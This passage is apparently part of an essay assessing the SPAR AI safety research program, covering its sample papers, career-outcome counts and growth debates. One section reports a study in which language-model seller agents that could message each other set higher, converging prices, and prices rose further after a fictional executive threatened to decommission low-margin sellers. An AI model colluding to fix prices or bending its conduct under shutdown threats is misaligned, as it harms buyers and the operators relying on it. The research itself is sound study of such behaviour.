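SPAR doesn't say how many papers each round produces, so checking the word "most" would require searching for every project's results. In May 2025, SPAR said that Spring 2025 projects had already been accepted to conferences "such as NeurIPS and ICML", but NeurIPS usually announces its decisions in September. SPAR's later announcements suggest that it may have meant earlier rounds.

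Some projects are easy to trace from SPAR's list to a publication. These show what a successful project can look like, but not how often SPAR projects succeed, because projects that produced nothing are much harder to trace.

#### Price-fixing by AI sellers

In Spring 2025, Andy Liu of Carnegie Mellon University mentored a project called "Benchmarking Language Agent Collusion in Bargaining Tasks". By July, Liu and all five mentees had a paper at an ICML workshop, a smaller event held alongside the main conference. They said they did all the work as part of SPAR.

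*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market in which language models played five sellers and five buyers. The sellers valued each lot at $80 and the buyers at $100, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They ran 30 rounds of trading per session and compared sellers that could message one another with sellers that couldn't.

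Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their prices became more alike. Their average sale price was $90.52, versus $87.71 for sellers that couldn't, though the margins of error overlap. They also made less total profit, perhaps because buyers accepted fewer of their offers. The researchers saw a clearer effect when they added a message from a fictional chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that didn't keep up their profit margins. The average price then rose to $96.26.

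#### What safety research to fund

"Funding priorities for AI safety & governance" was a governance project from the same round. Its mentor was Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and all four mentees co-authored the resulting report.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. The 53 who took part chose from 105 areas and rated their choices from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The team ranked the areas by multiplying their two average scores.

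The top-ranked area was forecasting which new abilities AI systems will gain as they grow, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. The exact order means little, since the top area received only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

It is unclear how much SPAR contributed. O'Brien's team had started consulting experts in autumn 2024 and opened the survey on 21 December, more than two weeks before SPAR's mentee applications closed. SPAR's research period began in February, when the survey had only a few weeks left. Unless the mentees were already involved, they probably worked mostly on the later responses, the analysis and the writing. The report's acknowledgments don't mention SPAR, so the evidence for a connection is that the names and subject match.

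Policy research often comes out through a think tank instead of a conference. *Lead, Own, Share* (Jacobine, 2025) links to a paper proposing that governments use state-owned investment funds to prepare for transformative AI. The research group Convergence Analysis hosts the paper on its website, under a SPAR economics fellowship.

#### Simplifying a language model

Luca Baroni and Galvin Khara joined a Spring 2025 project called "Do LLMs need LayerNorm?", mentored by Stefan Heimersheim. LayerNorm (layer normalization) rescales the numbers passing through a neural network. It helps with training but makes it harder to work out what each part of the network contributes to the output.

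In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), the team removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by training them further, and concluded that such models don't need it once they are in use. The largest model they changed was GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, so the finding may not carry over to the most capable systems.

Two participants in MARS, a program run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, developed the removal method and produced the final models. Baroni and Khara ran the experiments on the models' internal workings. Both SPAR and MARS could fairly list the paper among their results, so adding up the papers claimed by different programs would count some twice.

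#### Combining human and AI judgment

A Fall 2025 project led by Rishub Jain tested whether people and AI could make better judgments together than either could alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used 1,886 questions on subjects such as factual accuracy and spotting deception. The team collected answers from more than 420 people and from the AI model GPT-5-mini, then used each side's confidence to decide whose answer to accept.

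The combination raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for AI alone to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. When the researchers showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions rather than catching its mistakes.

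The result is modest but useful to anyone who hopes that human checks will make up for AI errors. The researchers credit SPAR with funding and help with recruiting, and say the project wouldn't have existed without it. Their statement is stronger evidence of SPAR's contribution than matching names on a project list, although it is the team's own judgment.

Papers can also appear soon after a round. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), from the Spring 2026 round, was online by July, about two months after the research period ended. Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, five months after their research period ended. A fair count of a round's papers would have to wait at least five months after the research period.

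### Counting careers

In September 2026, Kairos reported finding around 80 people who had gone into full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. It used an AI agent to look up past participants, and then staff checked each match by hand.

Kairos calls the figure conservative. It counted only full-time work at organizations it considers "mission-aligned" in AI safety or policy, which it describes as a fairly high bar. This would exclude part-time safety researchers, for example. The search may also have missed people who say little about their work online. The manual check could remove wrong matches but couldn't find people the search had missed.

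The 80 people came from all of Kairos's programs, including its support for university groups, and Kairos hasn't said how many took part in SPAR. Eighty is about 8% of the more than 1,000 people Kairos says it has trained, but this isn't a success rate for SPAR or Kairos. Many participants are still students, and those from recent rounds have had little time to change jobs. Others may never have wanted a full-time job in the field.

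The count also doesn't show that Kairos caused these career moves. People who apply to SPAR are already interested in AI safety, and mentors choose those they think will do well, so some would have found similar work anyway. Kairos believes it was mostly responsible for a large share of the moves, because it reaches people early, many of them had been through no other AI safety program, and surveys before and after its programs support this view. But it hasn't published the survey results, and people who had been through only Kairos's programs might have joined another one if Kairos had turned them down.

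In a testimonial on SPAR's front page, a former mentee named Greta wrote that Google had offered her an AI safety job during the program and that the experience had "no doubt helped". The program may well have helped, but SPAR chose which testimonials to show, and someone who gets such an offer within three months was probably already a strong candidate.

A better test would compare accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed out. Mentors often turn down strong applicants for lack of places, so both groups should be large enough. Kairos could follow both for two or three years and see how many people in each went into AI safety work. The Talent Commons database might make this easier, as Kairos hopes to use it to track the effects of training programs.

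### Is SPAR growing in the right way?

The two commenters who worried about Kairos's pace were writing about the whole organization. One advised it to be ready to fire people after expanding, and the other admitted to knowing little about its internal structure. Kairos's plan partly addresses their concern, since each main program will get its own team instead of sharing a handful of employees. That should keep SPAR from being neglected while Kairos starts new programs. It's still unclear whether Kairos can hire and train so many people at once without standards slipping.

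One commenter asked whether training more safety researchers might speed up AI development. In the commenter's hypothetical, AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine people working on capabilities. Plenty of people already want capabilities jobs because they pay well, so safety researchers could be the scarcer group, and training more of them might let companies move faster.

This reverses the university group organizer's point about neglect, because if companies need safety work to advance, its scarcity is what makes it useful to them. But the organizer also said that Kairos helps people think about whether to work at AI companies, and that it supports policy and political work as well as technical research.

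Neither side offered evidence on how much safety work limits the companies' speed. The answer probably varies by project. A project on international agreements has no obvious way to speed up AI development, but one that makes models more reliable could also make them easier to sell. One expert surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues warned of the top-ranked area that forecasting new capabilities could also help people develop them. SPAR asks mentors to explain how a project would reduce catastrophic risk, and it could also ask how the results might speed up AI development.

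Kairos itself has also raised doubts about how much the field needs more researchers. In April 2026, it argued that AI safety had become shorter of generalists than of researchers, meaning people who can start projects, run organizations and spend large amounts of funding well. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had listed a lack of researchers with the right technical skills among the field's main problems. These claims could both be true if the field needs more researchers but needs generalists more urgently.

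Kairos has responded by starting a residency for generalists while continuing to expand SPAR. Some SPAR participants may become good generalists, particularly mentors who learn to lead a team. But SPAR selects and trains people mainly for research, so a funder who agrees with Kairos about the shortage has reason to compare expanding SPAR with funding programs that train organizers and managers directly.
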